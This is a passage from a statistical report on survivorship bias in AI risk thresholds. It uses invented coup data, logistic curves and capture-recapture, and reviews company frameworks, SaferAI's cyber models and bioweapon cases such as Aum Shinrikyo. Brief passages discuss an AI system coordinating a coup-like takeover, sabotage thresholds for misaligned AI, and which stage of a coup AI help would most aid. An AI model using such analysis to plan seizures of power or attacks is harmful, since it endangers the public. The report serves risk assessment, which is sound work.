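4. Decide how to count partial successes.
5. Fit a success curve to the successes and failures together.
6. Read off the capability at which the curve reaches the stated probability.
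7. Report a range, and show how the answer changes under other reasonable choices.

Suppose that 40 groups have tried to overthrow a government. An attempt begins with a group's first open move and succeeds if the group removes the government and holds power for at least a year. Judges have rated each group's capability from 0 to 100, with weak groups at 20, middling groups at 50 and strong groups at 80. These scores are invented and unrelated to those in the earlier pool of 400.

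| Groups | Capability | Attempts | Successes | Raw rate | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20 | 20 | 1 | 5% | 7% | 0.5–21% |
| Middling | 50 | 12 | 3 | 25% | 27% | 8–53% |
| Strong | 80 | 8 | 5 | 63% | 61% | 29–88% |

The estimates differ from the raw rates because they start from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believed before seeing the data. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) explain the usual method in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. An analyst who starts with a Beta(a, b) prior and then sees r successes in n attempts ends up with Beta(a + r, b + n − r), which has a mean of (a + r) ÷ (a + b + n). The table uses Beta(0.5, 0.5), which is equivalent to adding half a success and half a failure to each row. For the weak groups, that gives 1.5 ÷ 21, or 7%. The extra half-cases keep the estimate from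 being 0% or 100% when a few attempts all happen to fail or all happen to succeed.

### Deciding what belongs in the pool

A rule such as "every attempt in these countries and years that appears in any of these five sources" selects attempts regardless of outcome. Choosing "the attempts that historians discuss most" makes selection depend on outcome, because historians write more about successes and spectacular failures.

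A harder question is whether to include attempts that could never have worked. Mahoney and Goertz (2004), in *The Possibility Principle*, advise researchers to select negative cases only where the outcome was possible. The generous count of Iberian expeditions similarly excludes those that found no empire. Suppose six of the weak groups attempted coups in countries where a large foreign garrison had orders to crush any attempt. Leaving out those six would raise the weak groups' estimate from 7% to 10%.

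Excluding groups that were defeated by a garrison is reasonable if the AI system under study would face no such garrison. But the rule then has to exclude every group that faced a garrison, including any that won. An analyst should keep groups that failed because an informer betrayed them, even if their attempts look hopeless in hindsight, because keeping a secret is one of the capabilities the task requires.

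Partial successes need a rule as well. Suppose two of the nine middling groups that failed held the capital for a month before losing it. They fail the one-year test, but a month in power could be enough to do terrible damage. Counting them as successes raises the estimate for middling groups from 27% to 42%. Estimating one curve for holding power for a month and another for a year is clearer than giving each of these groups half a point. Half a point could mean a half-sized result or an even chance of a full one, and these are very different for anyone planning precautions.

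### Rating capability without hindsight

Judges who know how an attempt ended tend to rate the winners too highly, as Denrell noted about business decisions. Suppose judges rate two of the three failed strong groups as middling because they assume a strong group would have won. The strong groups then have five successes in six attempts, and their estimate rises from 61% to 79%. The middling groups' estimate falls to 23%. The outcomes are unchanged, but the curve looks much steeper than it is.

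The best protection is to give judges files that stop at the first open move, with names and dates removed. This works quite well for an obscure colonel but poorly for Pizarro, whom any judge would recognize.

The capability rating also has to measure something that affects success. *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) found that the standard measure of relative military power is barely better than random guessing at predicting the outcomes of military disputes between states. Using machine learning on the same underlying data, Carroll and Kenkel built a measure that predicted outcomes far better. So a flat success curve can mean that capability hardly matters, or that the analyst has measured it badly. If the judges had assigned their scores at random, all three rows would have success rates near the base rate of 23%, and no capability level on the scale would reach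 a 50% success rate.

Judges should rate the circumstances too, because actors choose when to act. *Resolve, Capabilities, and the Outcomes of Interstate Disputes, 1816-1976* (Maoz, 1983) compares strength and resolve as explanations for why states that start disputes win disproportionately often. If weak groups wait for better moments than strong ones do, the fitted curve of success against capability is too flat.

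### Fitting the curve and reading off the threshold

A common choice for the success curve is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped and makes the logarithm of the odds rise in a straight line with capability:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × c

Here p is the chance of success, c is capability, the slope β₁ controls how steeply the chance rises with capability, and the intercept β₀ shifts the curve left or right. Fitting the equation to the 40 attempts, including the half-cases, gives an intercept of −3.54 and a slope of 0.0501. For a 50% chance of success, the left-hand side is zero, so the capability threshold is 3.54 ÷ 0.0501, or about 71. For a 10% chance, the left-hand side is −2.20, so the threshold is about 27.

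An analyst who had data on only the nine winners could not fit a useful curve. Because all nine succeeded, the best fit would be a 100% chance of success at any capability. The analyst would have to rely on the winners' scores instead.

| Capability taken from the nine winners | Value | Chance of success there on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Least capable winner | 20 | 7% |
| Average winner | 63 | 41% |
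| Largest group of winners | 80 | 62% |

The least capable winner's score is 51 points below the 50% threshold, and the largest group's score is 9 points above it. The least capable winner's score is fairly close to the 10% threshold, but only by luck, because if that one weak group had lost, the least capable winner would have scored 50.

The thresholds are very uncertain. Other curves fit the 40 outcomes almost as well, and they give a 90% range of about 57 to 100 for the 50% threshold and from the bottom of the scale to about 43 for the 10% threshold. The half-cases also affect the low end, because they raise the weak groups' estimate from 5% to 7%. Without them, the 10% threshold is 32 instead of 27, and the 50% threshold barely changes.

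*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the research organization METR, uses the same kind of curve for AI. METR gives an AI model many tasks and fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. The actor stays the same and the difficulty varies, measured by how long a human expert takes. METR calls the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50% the model's time horizon.

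METR's time horizon estimates show how much such a threshold can depend on the shape of the curve. The forum essay *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, completed almost 60% of the tasks that take a person one to two hours. But its estimated 50% time horizon was only 59 minutes, because it completed none of the two-to-four-hour tasks and those failures lowered the whole curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that a correction to the fitting method lowered the 50% time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

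More cases near the threshold make the estimate more precise. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the number of tasks that take at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. In the invented pool, the 50% threshold lies between the middling and strong groups, where there are no cases. Ten more attempts by groups rated around 70 would therefore narrow the estimate more than ten more by weak groups. An analyst of past coups can't add new cases the way METR can add tasks, but can look first for past attempts in that region.

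### Failures that nobody recorded

If the sources captured only half of the weak groups' failures, the true number is 38 instead of 19, and the estimate falls from 7% to about 4% (1.5 ÷ 40). Refitting the curve moves the 10% threshold from 27 to 34 but leaves the 50% threshold at about 70. The missing failures therefore matter most to someone worried about small chances of enormous harm.

The share that went unrecorded is usually a guess, but capture-recapture can sometimes turn it into an estimate. Biologists developed the method to count animals. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many in a second catch already have a mark. Lists of events can play the part of the two catches. Suppose newspapers reported 14 of the weak groups' failures, court records mention 8, and 3 are in both, which makes 19 different failures. The newspapers caught 3 of the 8 in the court records.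 If they caught the same share of all failures, the total is

N = A × B ÷ M = 14 × 8 ÷ 3 ≈ 37

where A and B are the lengths of the two lists and M is the number of cases on both. About half the failures are missing.

In *Multiple Systems Estimation*, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that uses such methods to count victims of violence, sets out four assumptions behind this formula. One is that the set of cases doesn't change during the count, which is no problem for past events. Another is that the analyst matches cases across the lists without error. If one of the three matches were actually two different plots, the overlap would be 2 and the estimate would rise to 56.

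The formula also assumes that every case has the same chance of getting onto a given list. But a bloody uprising is more likely than a bungled one to interest both reporters and prosecutors. Such cases increase the overlap between lists, so the formula underestimates the total. Finally, the formula assumes that the lists are independent. If reporters find their stories in court records, the overlap is again too large and the estimate too low. HRDAG (2015) gives the example of police and municipal social workers, whose lists may both draw on communities that trust the government. Lists can also overlap too little, for instance when two groups of researchers cover different regions, and the estimate is then too high.

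HRDAG considers two-list estimates inappropriate in most cases for this reason. With three or more lists, an analyst can model links between lists and unequal chances of appearing on them, though not always both at once. Errors in matching records across lists remain a problem. Coup datasets would need particular care, since many rely on the same newspapers. Even with many lists, the estimate will miss plots that had no chance of appearing on any of them.

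Studies in other fields suggest how large the gaps can be:

- Hendrix and Salehyan (2015), in *No News Is Good News*, compared reports from two news agencies on conflict events in Africa. They estimated that the agencies together captured about 76% of events, and missed far fewer of the significant ones.
- Zens and Sigman (2026), in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, sorted the sources for 1,562 deadly incidents into four types and estimated that the records contain 60–71% of all such incidents. The smallest were the likeliest to be missing.
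- In Colombia, HRDAG worked with 112 databases from 44 organizations. Gargiulo, in *All is Not Lost with Incomplete Datasets*, reports that four types of violence during the armed conflict were probably underreported by 40–55% on average.

A weak group's failed attempt, which may end with a few arrests, is more likely to go unrecorded than a successful seizure of power. The correction for unrecorded attempts therefore has to be separate for successes and failures, and preferably for weak and strong groups. HRDAG similarly makes separate estimates by region and by perpetrator.

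Another problem, which would also affect most histories of coups, is that a single organization compiled all of Zens and Sigman's sources. When its records don't mention a media report of a shipwreck, there may have been no report, or the staff may have left it out because they already had the case from another source. These omissions make the overlap between sources look too small and the estimate of the hidden total too large.

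### Collecting only some of the failures

Rating the capability of hundreds of failed groups can take years, but *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) shows that researchers don't have to rate them all. In its data on 303,814 pairs of countries, each observed for one year, only 1,042 pairs were at war. Researchers can collect data on all the pairs at war and a small random sample of the peaceful ones, and save as much as 99% of the cost of data collection.

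This looks like the selection on outcomes that Geddes warned against. It's safe because the sample contains both outcomes and the analyst corrects for the selection afterwards. The sample gives a good estimate of the slope β₁, which is the effect of capability. The intercept β₀ comes out too high because the sample contains too large a share of successes. The corrected intercept is

β₀ = β̂₀ − ln[((1 − τ) ÷ τ) × (ȳ ÷ (1 − ȳ))]

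where β̂₀ is the intercept from the sample, τ is the true success rate in the pool, and ȳ is the success rate in the sample.

Suppose an analyst rates all nine successful groups but only 10 of the 31 that failed. The success rate in the sample is 9 ÷ 19, or 47%, while the true rate is 9 ÷ 40, or 22.5%. The expression in square brackets is (31 ÷ 9) × (9 ÷ 10) = 3.1, and its natural logarithm is 1.13. Subtracting 1.13 from the intercept divides each group's estimated odds of success by 3.1.

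| Groups | Successes | Sampled failures | Rate in sample | Corrected rate | Raw rate in full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 | 6 | 14% | 5% | 5% |
| Middling | 3 | 3 | 50% | 24% | 25% |
| Strong | 5 | 1 | 83% | 62% | 63% |

A logistic curve fitted to the sample without the correction gives a 50% threshold of 51. The correction raises the threshold to 71, almost exactly what the full pool gives.

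The method depends on a random sample of failures. If the analyst took the ten best-known failures, most might come from strong groups, and the correction would not fix the slope. King and Zeng describe a study that compares liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random selection of Americans. The patients have sought medical care as well as having cancer, so the study would confuse the two differences. An analyst would make a similar mistake by taking successful coups from detailed histories and failed ones from brief news items, because the histories would include advantages that the news items left out.

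King and Zeng suggest starting with as many failures as successes and adding more failures until the confidence intervals are narrow enough. Failures beyond two to five per success usually add little.

The correction also requires the true success rate, which unrecorded failures make uncertain. Zelig, a software package that includes King and Zeng's method, accepts lower and upper bounds for that rate. In this example, if the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, the 50% threshold would range from 88 at the lowest rate to 64 at the highest. An analyst who can't narrow that range can still report how strongly capability affects success, because the slope doesn't depend on the rate.

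Nine successes are very few for any such model. Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, explains that the difficulty comes from having few cases with the rarer outcome, not from rarity itself. He would worry about 20 events in a sample of 1,000 but much less about 200 in 10,000. King and Zeng offer a separate correction for small samples, but the teaching notes *Analyzing Rare Events with Logistic Regression* warn that it overcorrects somewhat with fewer than 200 cases and recommend penalized likelihood. Adding half a success and half a failure to each row is a simple method related to penalized likelihood.

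### When nobody has succeeded

Some pools contain no successes, as a pool of attempts by complete novices might. A success rate of zero doesn't show that success is impossible, but it does limit how likely success can be. If each of n independent attempts has a chance p of success, the probability that they all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the record is the one that makes this probability 5%:

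(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives the rule of three, p ≈ 3 ÷ n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it for more than 30 cases to surgeons reporting no deaths from a new operation. After 50 failures and no successes, the rule gives an upper limit of 6%. After 20 failures, it gives 15%, slightly more than the exact 14%.

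Ruling out a 0.1% chance of success, the relevant threshold when a harm is a thousand times as large as the cost of preventing it, would take about 3,000 independent failures. No history of coups or conquests contains nearly that many. Even more failures would be needed if many groups copied the same bad plan, because their failures would not be fully independent.

The best estimate is lower than the upper limit. After 20 failures and no successes, the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior gives an estimate of 2.4%, and a prior that treats every probability as equally likely gives 4.5%. Winkler and colleagues show that supposedly neutral priors give very different estimates when there are no successes, and argue that analysts should use what they already know. In their example, 167 patients receive a new drug and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the risk, but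 the older drug caused reactions in only 0.15% of patients. Starting from that figure, Winkler and colleagues estimate the risk at 0.02%, with an upper limit of about 0.1%.

They also warn that using the upper limit in further calculations, in an attempt to be cautious, can make a danger look smaller. One of them had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare disorder, after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. Using the rule-of-three limit as the false-alarm rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while using their best estimate of that rate gave 5.3%.

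The same can happen with a threat from AI. In the pool of 40, AI help that made a weak group as capable as a strong one would raise its chance of success from 7% to 61%, a gain of 54 percentage points. An analyst who cautiously used 21%, the top of the weak groups' range, would understate the gain as 40 points.

### What the failed groups lacked

A failure is more informative if the analyst knows at which stage it happened. In the invented pool, a group has to take the capital, then win over the rest of the army, then hold power for a year.

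| Groups | Took the capital | Then won over the army | Then held power for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 12 of 20 (60%) | 2 of 12 (17%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Middling | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4 of 9 (44%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Strong | 7 of 8 (88%) | 6 of 7 (86%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |

Multiplying across a row gives the group's overall success rate. Weak groups were reasonably good at taking the capital but nearly always failed to win over the army. If an AI system helped them plan the first assault as well as a strong group does, their chance of success would rise only from 5% to 7%. Help that made them as persuasive as a strong group would raise it to 26%. A researcher who studied only the winners couldn't have learned this, because every winner passed all three stages.

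A developer could use such a table to decide what to test. A model that writes excellent assault plans would be less worrying here than one that can convince officers the coup has already succeeded, which matches Singh's account of why generals do better than captains.

The later columns have survivorship bias too, though. Only two weak groups got as far as having to hold power. Both had already won over an army, so they may have been much more capable than the other eighteen. The 26% figure also holds only if improving one stage leaves the others unchanged, but an army that joins because of a clever deception might desert when it learns the truth. And a group that failed at the first stage may have lacked everything it needed for the later ones as well, so its failure there doesn't show that it lacked only one capability.

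### One system, several pools

Suppose the analyst now wants the chance that an AI system rated 50 would succeed against a divided government. The analyst could place the system in many different pools, and each would produce a different estimate.

| Pool | Attempts | Successes | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40, plus 100 from an earlier century | 140 | 16 | 12% | 7–17% |
| All 40 | 40 | 9 | 23% | 12–37% |
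| Middling groups | 12 | 3 | 27% | 8–53% |
| Middling groups against divided governments | 4 | 2 | 50% | 12–88% |

Choosing which attempts to count is an example of what philosophers call the reference-class problem. The largest pool gives the most precise estimate, but most of its cases have little in common with the system in question. Restricting the pool to the most relevant cases leaves almost no precision, and adding one more condition, such as a government that had prior warning, might leave no cases at all. Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that probability is always conditional, so a chance of success must be stated relative to specified conditions. He concedes that this doesn't settle which conditions to use when making a decision.

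An analyst can compromise by using a broader pool as the prior for a narrower one. Middling groups facing united governments succeeded once in eight attempts, for an estimate of 17%. If the analyst counts that estimate as four attempts and adds it to the four against divided governments, two of which succeeded, the result is (2 + 4 × 0.17) ÷ 8, or 33%. Counting it as eight attempts gives 28%. The weight is a judgment about how similar the two situations are, so the analyst should report results for more than one weight.

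The same applies to the thresholds. The table below repeats the calculation, including the half-cases, under each of the choices above. For the split by circumstances, suppose that weak, middling and strong groups won 1 of 5, 2 of 4 and 3 of 3 attempts against divided governments, and 0 of 15, 1 of 8 and 2 of 5 against united ones.

| Pool or coding | Attempts | 10% threshold | 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
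| All recorded attempts | 40 | 27 | 71 |
| Without the six attempts that faced a foreign garrison | 34 | 22 | 71 |
| With as many weak failures again that went unrecorded | 59 | 34 | 70 |
| Holding the capital for a month counts as success | 40 | 20 | 65 |
| Divided governments only | 12 | About 0 | 45 |
| United governments only | 28 | 41 | 85 |

The 50% threshold barely changes with how the garrisons or the unrecorded failures are treated, so an analyst who cares about that threshold needn't spend months on either. It does differ by 40 points between united and divided governments. The 10% threshold changes with every choice. On these curves, an AI system rated 50 would have about a 15% chance against a united government and a 55% chance against a divided one. A single threshold of 71 for the whole pool would describe neither situation. Better evidence about which kind of government the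 system would face would be more useful than a more precise rating of the system.

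## Do current AI risk assessments count failed attempts?

AI companies decide when to tighten precautions partly by comparing a model's abilities with people's. They usually choose a type of person or group for the comparison, such as a science graduate or a well-funded team, rather than a famous individual. This avoids the crudest form of survivorship bias, because these types aren't chosen for having succeeded. But the companies don't state in their frameworks how often such people have tried to cause a catastrophe or how often they failed.

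### The people behind the danger levels

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has a threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage.

Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel weapons in May. The human actor in this threshold is a well-resourced team, such as a program with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top universities. A model crosses the threshold if the team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

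One benchmark in Anthropic's threshold for automated research is whether models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Its threshold for misaligned AI has no human benchmark. A widely trusted system meets that threshold if it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.

None of these thresholds includes a probability of success. "Significantly help" could describe raising someone's chance from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. Both triple the chance, but the second adds twenty times as many successes per attempt. An analyst can't tell which applies without knowing how often people fail without the model. Companies also call these levels capability thresholds, but this report uses the term more strictly, for levels with a stated chance of success.

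OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar structure. For biological and chemical threats, its High level concerns helping novices with some relevant training create a known threat, and its Critical level includes helping an expert develop a dangerous new one. The cyber levels mostly describe what a model can do by itself, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended systems. OpenAI (2026) said in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach.

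In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing to release. It cited internal evaluations and expert assessments, and in September OpenAI placed Astra at that level. Such evidence can show what a model can do, but not how often real attackers with the same abilities succeed.

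OpenAI also decides which capabilities to track. According to The Decoder, the danger a capability poses must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. One past success could be enough to make a danger plausible, even alongside a hundred failures. Plausibility is a reasonable test for deciding what to track, but it can't establish how capable an attacker has to be.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* comes closer to including a probability. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps actors with low to medium resources in a way that leads to additional *expected* harm on a severe scale. Expected harm depends on the probability of harm as well as its size, so applying the definition strictly would mean estimating how often such actors succeed. Google DeepMind doesn't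 give such an estimate for this level.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organization RAND, sorts hacking operations into five classes of operational capacity (OC). OC1 is an amateur effort, roughly one person working for several days with up to $1,000. OC3 is about ten experienced professionals working for months with up to $1 million. OC5 is a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with about a thousand experts and up to $1 billion.

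RAND defines the classes by what goes into an operation, so an amateur who spends $1,000 and gets nothing is still in OC1. The scale is therefore well suited to rating attackers without hindsight, but it doesn't provide success rates. RAND's report discusses which attacks each class could feasibly carry out, based on experts' judgment instead of a count of attempts.

AI companies can see people trying to misuse their models, which gives them a source of data that historians of coups lack. In September, Anthropic (2026) published case studies of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, and tried to measure how much AI had added to the attackers' speed, scale and depth. A company could compile an attempt pool from its records of attempted misuse, including the accounts it banned before they did any harm. Published case studies cover only a selection from that pool, and none of the thresholds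 above refers to a count of attempts.

Incidents influence the companies' overall judgments. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. To calculate the rate of such incidents, an analyst would also need the number of comparable runs without an incident.

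### Six precedents without a failure

Ze Shen Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* pairs each of six catastrophic AI risks with a historical precedent.

| Risk | Precedent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Anthrax letters in the United States, 2001 | Five people died and 17 others fell ill |
| Cyber offense | Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked an Iranian nuclear plant | Reportedly put about 1,000 centrifuges out of use |
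| Sudden loss of control | Military coup in Chile, 1973 | Seventeen years of dictatorship |
| Gradual loss of control | Flash Crash on American stock markets, 2010 | Almost $1 trillion in value vanished, and prices rebounded within half an hour |
| Environmental harm | Chemicals that damaged the ozone layer | More skin cancer, then a treaty to phase the chemicals out |
| Geopolitical conflict | The Cold War | Proxy wars, but no direct war between the superpowers |

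None of the six precedents is a failed attempt. The anthrax letters, Stuxnet and the coup were deliberate attempts, and all three at least partly succeeded. The market crash and the ozone damage were unintended, so a success rate makes little sense for them. The equivalent figure for the crash would be the share of days on which automated trading ran without a crash. The Cold War was a long rivalry that never led to the direct war people feared most.

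Most of Chin's claims don't require a count of failed attempts, because they are about what could happen, and a single success is enough to support them. He writes that the Chilean coup "illustrates the possibility" of an established system suddenly losing control, and that an AI system could conceivably organize something similar by coordinating people remotely. He assigns no probabilities to any of the risks.

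He goes further and describes such a takeover as difficult to prevent. That description fits a coup led by the heads of the armed forces, but not the tank regiment's failed revolt that June.

The anthrax case has a similar limitation. Chin notes that the perpetrator had sophisticated laboratory equipment and knew how to grow and dry highly purified spores. He then raises the concern that AI could let people with less specialized knowledge carry out similar attacks. That may be right, but an expert's success is no evidence of how far a novice would get.

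### A risk model that includes failed attacks

SaferAI, a research organization that studies AI risk management, has developed a method that accounts for failures. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object that company frameworks measure only capabilities, which are the source of a risk, not the risk itself. They add that predictions using words like "significantly" are hard to prove wrong. Aviation regulators, by contrast, require that failures that would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

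The method calculates the expected harm per year from one kind of attack:

expected harm = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per success

The chance of success is itself a product. An attack consists of steps such as getting into a network, moving through it and stealing data, and in the model it succeeds only if every step does:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | step 2) × …

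Each factor after the first is the chance that a step works if the one before it did. Suppose 100 gangs each launch 20 attacks a year, and each attack has four steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The chance that an attack succeeds is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, so 125 of the 2,000 attacks succeed. If each success does $200,000 of damage, the expected harm is $25 million a year.

An analyst who didn't know about the 1,875 failures would get the same answer, because 125 successes at $200,000 each also make $25 million. The failures matter when the analyst estimates what AI would change. If AI added ten percentage points to the overall chance of success, 2,000 attempts would produce 325 successes instead of 125. But if the 125 successes had come from only 250 attempts, with a 50% chance each, the same help would raise them only to 150. Harm would increase by 160% in the first case and by 20% in the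 second.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine types of attack, ranging from phishing by amateurs (OC1 on RAND's scale) through ransomware and sabotage of infrastructure to espionage by the most capable states (OC5). The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' tactics. In some of the models, an attempt starts only once the preparations are complete, so a gang that never finishes them reduces the number of attempts instead of adding a failure.

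The baselines describe a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. They draw on threat intelligence, case studies, news reports, and data from police, government agencies and security companies, mostly from two or three years before the paper. One cybersecurity expert reviewed each model, and the team usually accepted the expert's suggested changes.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that these sources are weak, because attackers mostly reveal only their successes and there is little data on success rates for each step by type of attacker and defender. They put wide ranges around their estimates to allow for this. The ranges show how uncertain an estimate is, but they don't correct it if the missing data are mostly failures.

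The team estimated uplift using two sets of test problems for AI, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws). Experts judged how an AI system that could solve a given problem would change each factor in the model. The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on a single model, which covered ransomware attacks on small companies. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed one another's reasoning in a workshop and estimated everything again.

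With ten factors and five problems from each set, each expert made up to 50 estimates per round. Repeating this for nine models would have taken too long, so for the rest the team used simulated experts, which were copies of the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5, each instructed to answer as one of five invented specialists. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the factors together widened the gap, and in some cases the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

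The AI of 2025 raised the expected harm in seven of the nine models, with the largest proportional increase for amateur phishing. Expected harm fell in the other two, ransomware against large companies and espionage by top states. The simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder these attackers, but they also gave much narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average for reasons unrelated to AI. None of the four factors explained most of the uplift across the models, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

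Seven out of nine is less informative than it sounds, because the team included only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference. It also dropped scenarios it considered unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. That is sensible when time is short, but nearly everyone who has tried such attacks so far has failed, and a large uplift would matter most there.

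Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, because the science is young and the method has many limitations. They publish the numbers so that critics can identify which estimates they disagree with. Their advice is right, since one expert put a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently without noticing the baseline. The models are more useful for showing which missing data would change the answer, and success rates for individual steps are among the most important of these data.

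### Aum Shinrikyo and the record of biological attacks

Failures are especially important for biological weapons because so few attempts have succeeded. The best-documented case is Aum Shinrikyo, a very wealthy Japanese religious group with several trained scientists. Its members released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing about twenty people and injuring thousands.

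Aum also attempted seven biological attacks between 1990 and 1995, three with botulinum toxin and four with anthrax, according to a chronology from the Monterey Institute. As far as anyone knows, they killed nobody. The anthrax was a vaccine strain that was harmless to people. In a study based partly on interviews with imprisoned members, Richard Danzig and colleagues concluded that chemical weapons are probably easier for such groups to produce than biological ones.

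A list of successful attacks would include the subway attack and leave out all seven biological attempts. A reader could then conclude that a rich group with a few scientists can master weapons of mass destruction in general. The full record suggests that the same group, with the same money, had a much better chance with chemical weapons than with biological ones. It also shows how far the sarin attacks fell short of the group's plans, since it had built a plant meant to produce sarin by the ton.

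Seven failures don't put a tight limit on the chance of success, though. The rule of three is too rough for so few attempts, but the exact calculation, 1 − 0.05^(1/7), gives an upper limit of 35% per attempt. This assumes the seven attempts were independent, when the same few people were repeating the same mistakes. If the botulinum and anthrax programs count as one attempt each, the upper limit rises to 78%.

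The Aum case is also subject to selection bias. Investigators learned about most of the group's biological work only because the subway attack led to mass arrests. A group that failed with biological weapons and never tried anything else might have left no record.

Murray and colleagues point out in their methodology paper that the lack of biological attacks in recent years also sets an upper limit on the risk. If no terrorist group has killed a thousand people with a biological weapon in 50 years, and the risk was the same every year, that limit is about 6% a year. It applies to the number of attempts and their chance of success combined, so it is the same whether many people try and fail or hardly anyone tries. AI that made novices more skilled would be much more dangerous if many people were already trying.

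Aum is also a useful test of Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, which rests on the view that scarce expertise is the main barrier. The group failed despite having far more than the millions of dollars in Anthropic's example, which fits that view fairly well. But it was also secretive and badly run, and its members chose a useless strain. An AI system that supplied the missing expertise might have corrected the choice of strain without making the group better organized.

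### A trial that counted every failure

A laboratory trial avoids most of these problems because the researchers know who tried. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues recruited 153 novices and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and large language models (LLMs). The participants attempted harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic code.

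| Group | Participants | Completed the core sequence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 77 | 4 | 5.2% |
| Internet only | 76 | 5 | 6.6% |

Four of the 77 novices who had help from a language model succeeded, and the group without that help did about as well. An account of only those four would make AI assistance look very dangerous because it would omit the 73 failures and the comparison group.

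Nine successes are too few to show that the models made no difference. A rough calculation from these counts gives a 95% range for language models' effect on the success rate, from a drop of about nine percentage points to a rise of about six. A six-point rise would nearly double the success rate. Participants with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, although that gap could be due to chance.

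The models date from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. As of early October 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with newer models. The result is therefore better evidence of how often novices fail without AI than of how much today's AI would help them.

Written tests can make AI look more helpful than laboratory work does. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes a trial in which people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards averaged 63%. That is about 2.5 times the internet-only score, and Anthropic's benchmark for stronger protections was 2.8 times. The report adds that "all participants hit critical failures". If a critical failure is enough to stop a real attack, none of the plans would have succeeded, despite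 the much higher scores with Claude.

The two trials used different models, tasks and participants, so their results don't contradict each other. A better plan can be a real step towards a weapon, but a developer who treated the 2.5 ratio of scores as a ratio of success rates would be assuming that success rises in proportion to the quality of the plan.

### The case for thresholds without base rates

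Companies have good reasons to set thresholds without counting failures. A developer can find out fairly quickly whether a model answers expert questions about viruses, but nobody can measure how often biological attacks succeed. SaferAI needed nine experts and several rounds of work to produce one set of human estimates, which it considers too uncertain to act on. If a company held off until it had reliable base rates, it would wait a long time while its models kept improving.

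Anthropic also argues that the base rate matters less when the harm is extreme. In its February report, it acknowledges that past chemical and biological attacks have been "rare with limited casualties", but it treats even a modest increase in the risk as a high priority. A pandemic could do so much damage that the expected harm is large even if few people try to cause one. This argument is sound, because a precaution against a 0.1% chance of harm is worthwhile if the harm would be a thousand times the cost of the precaution.

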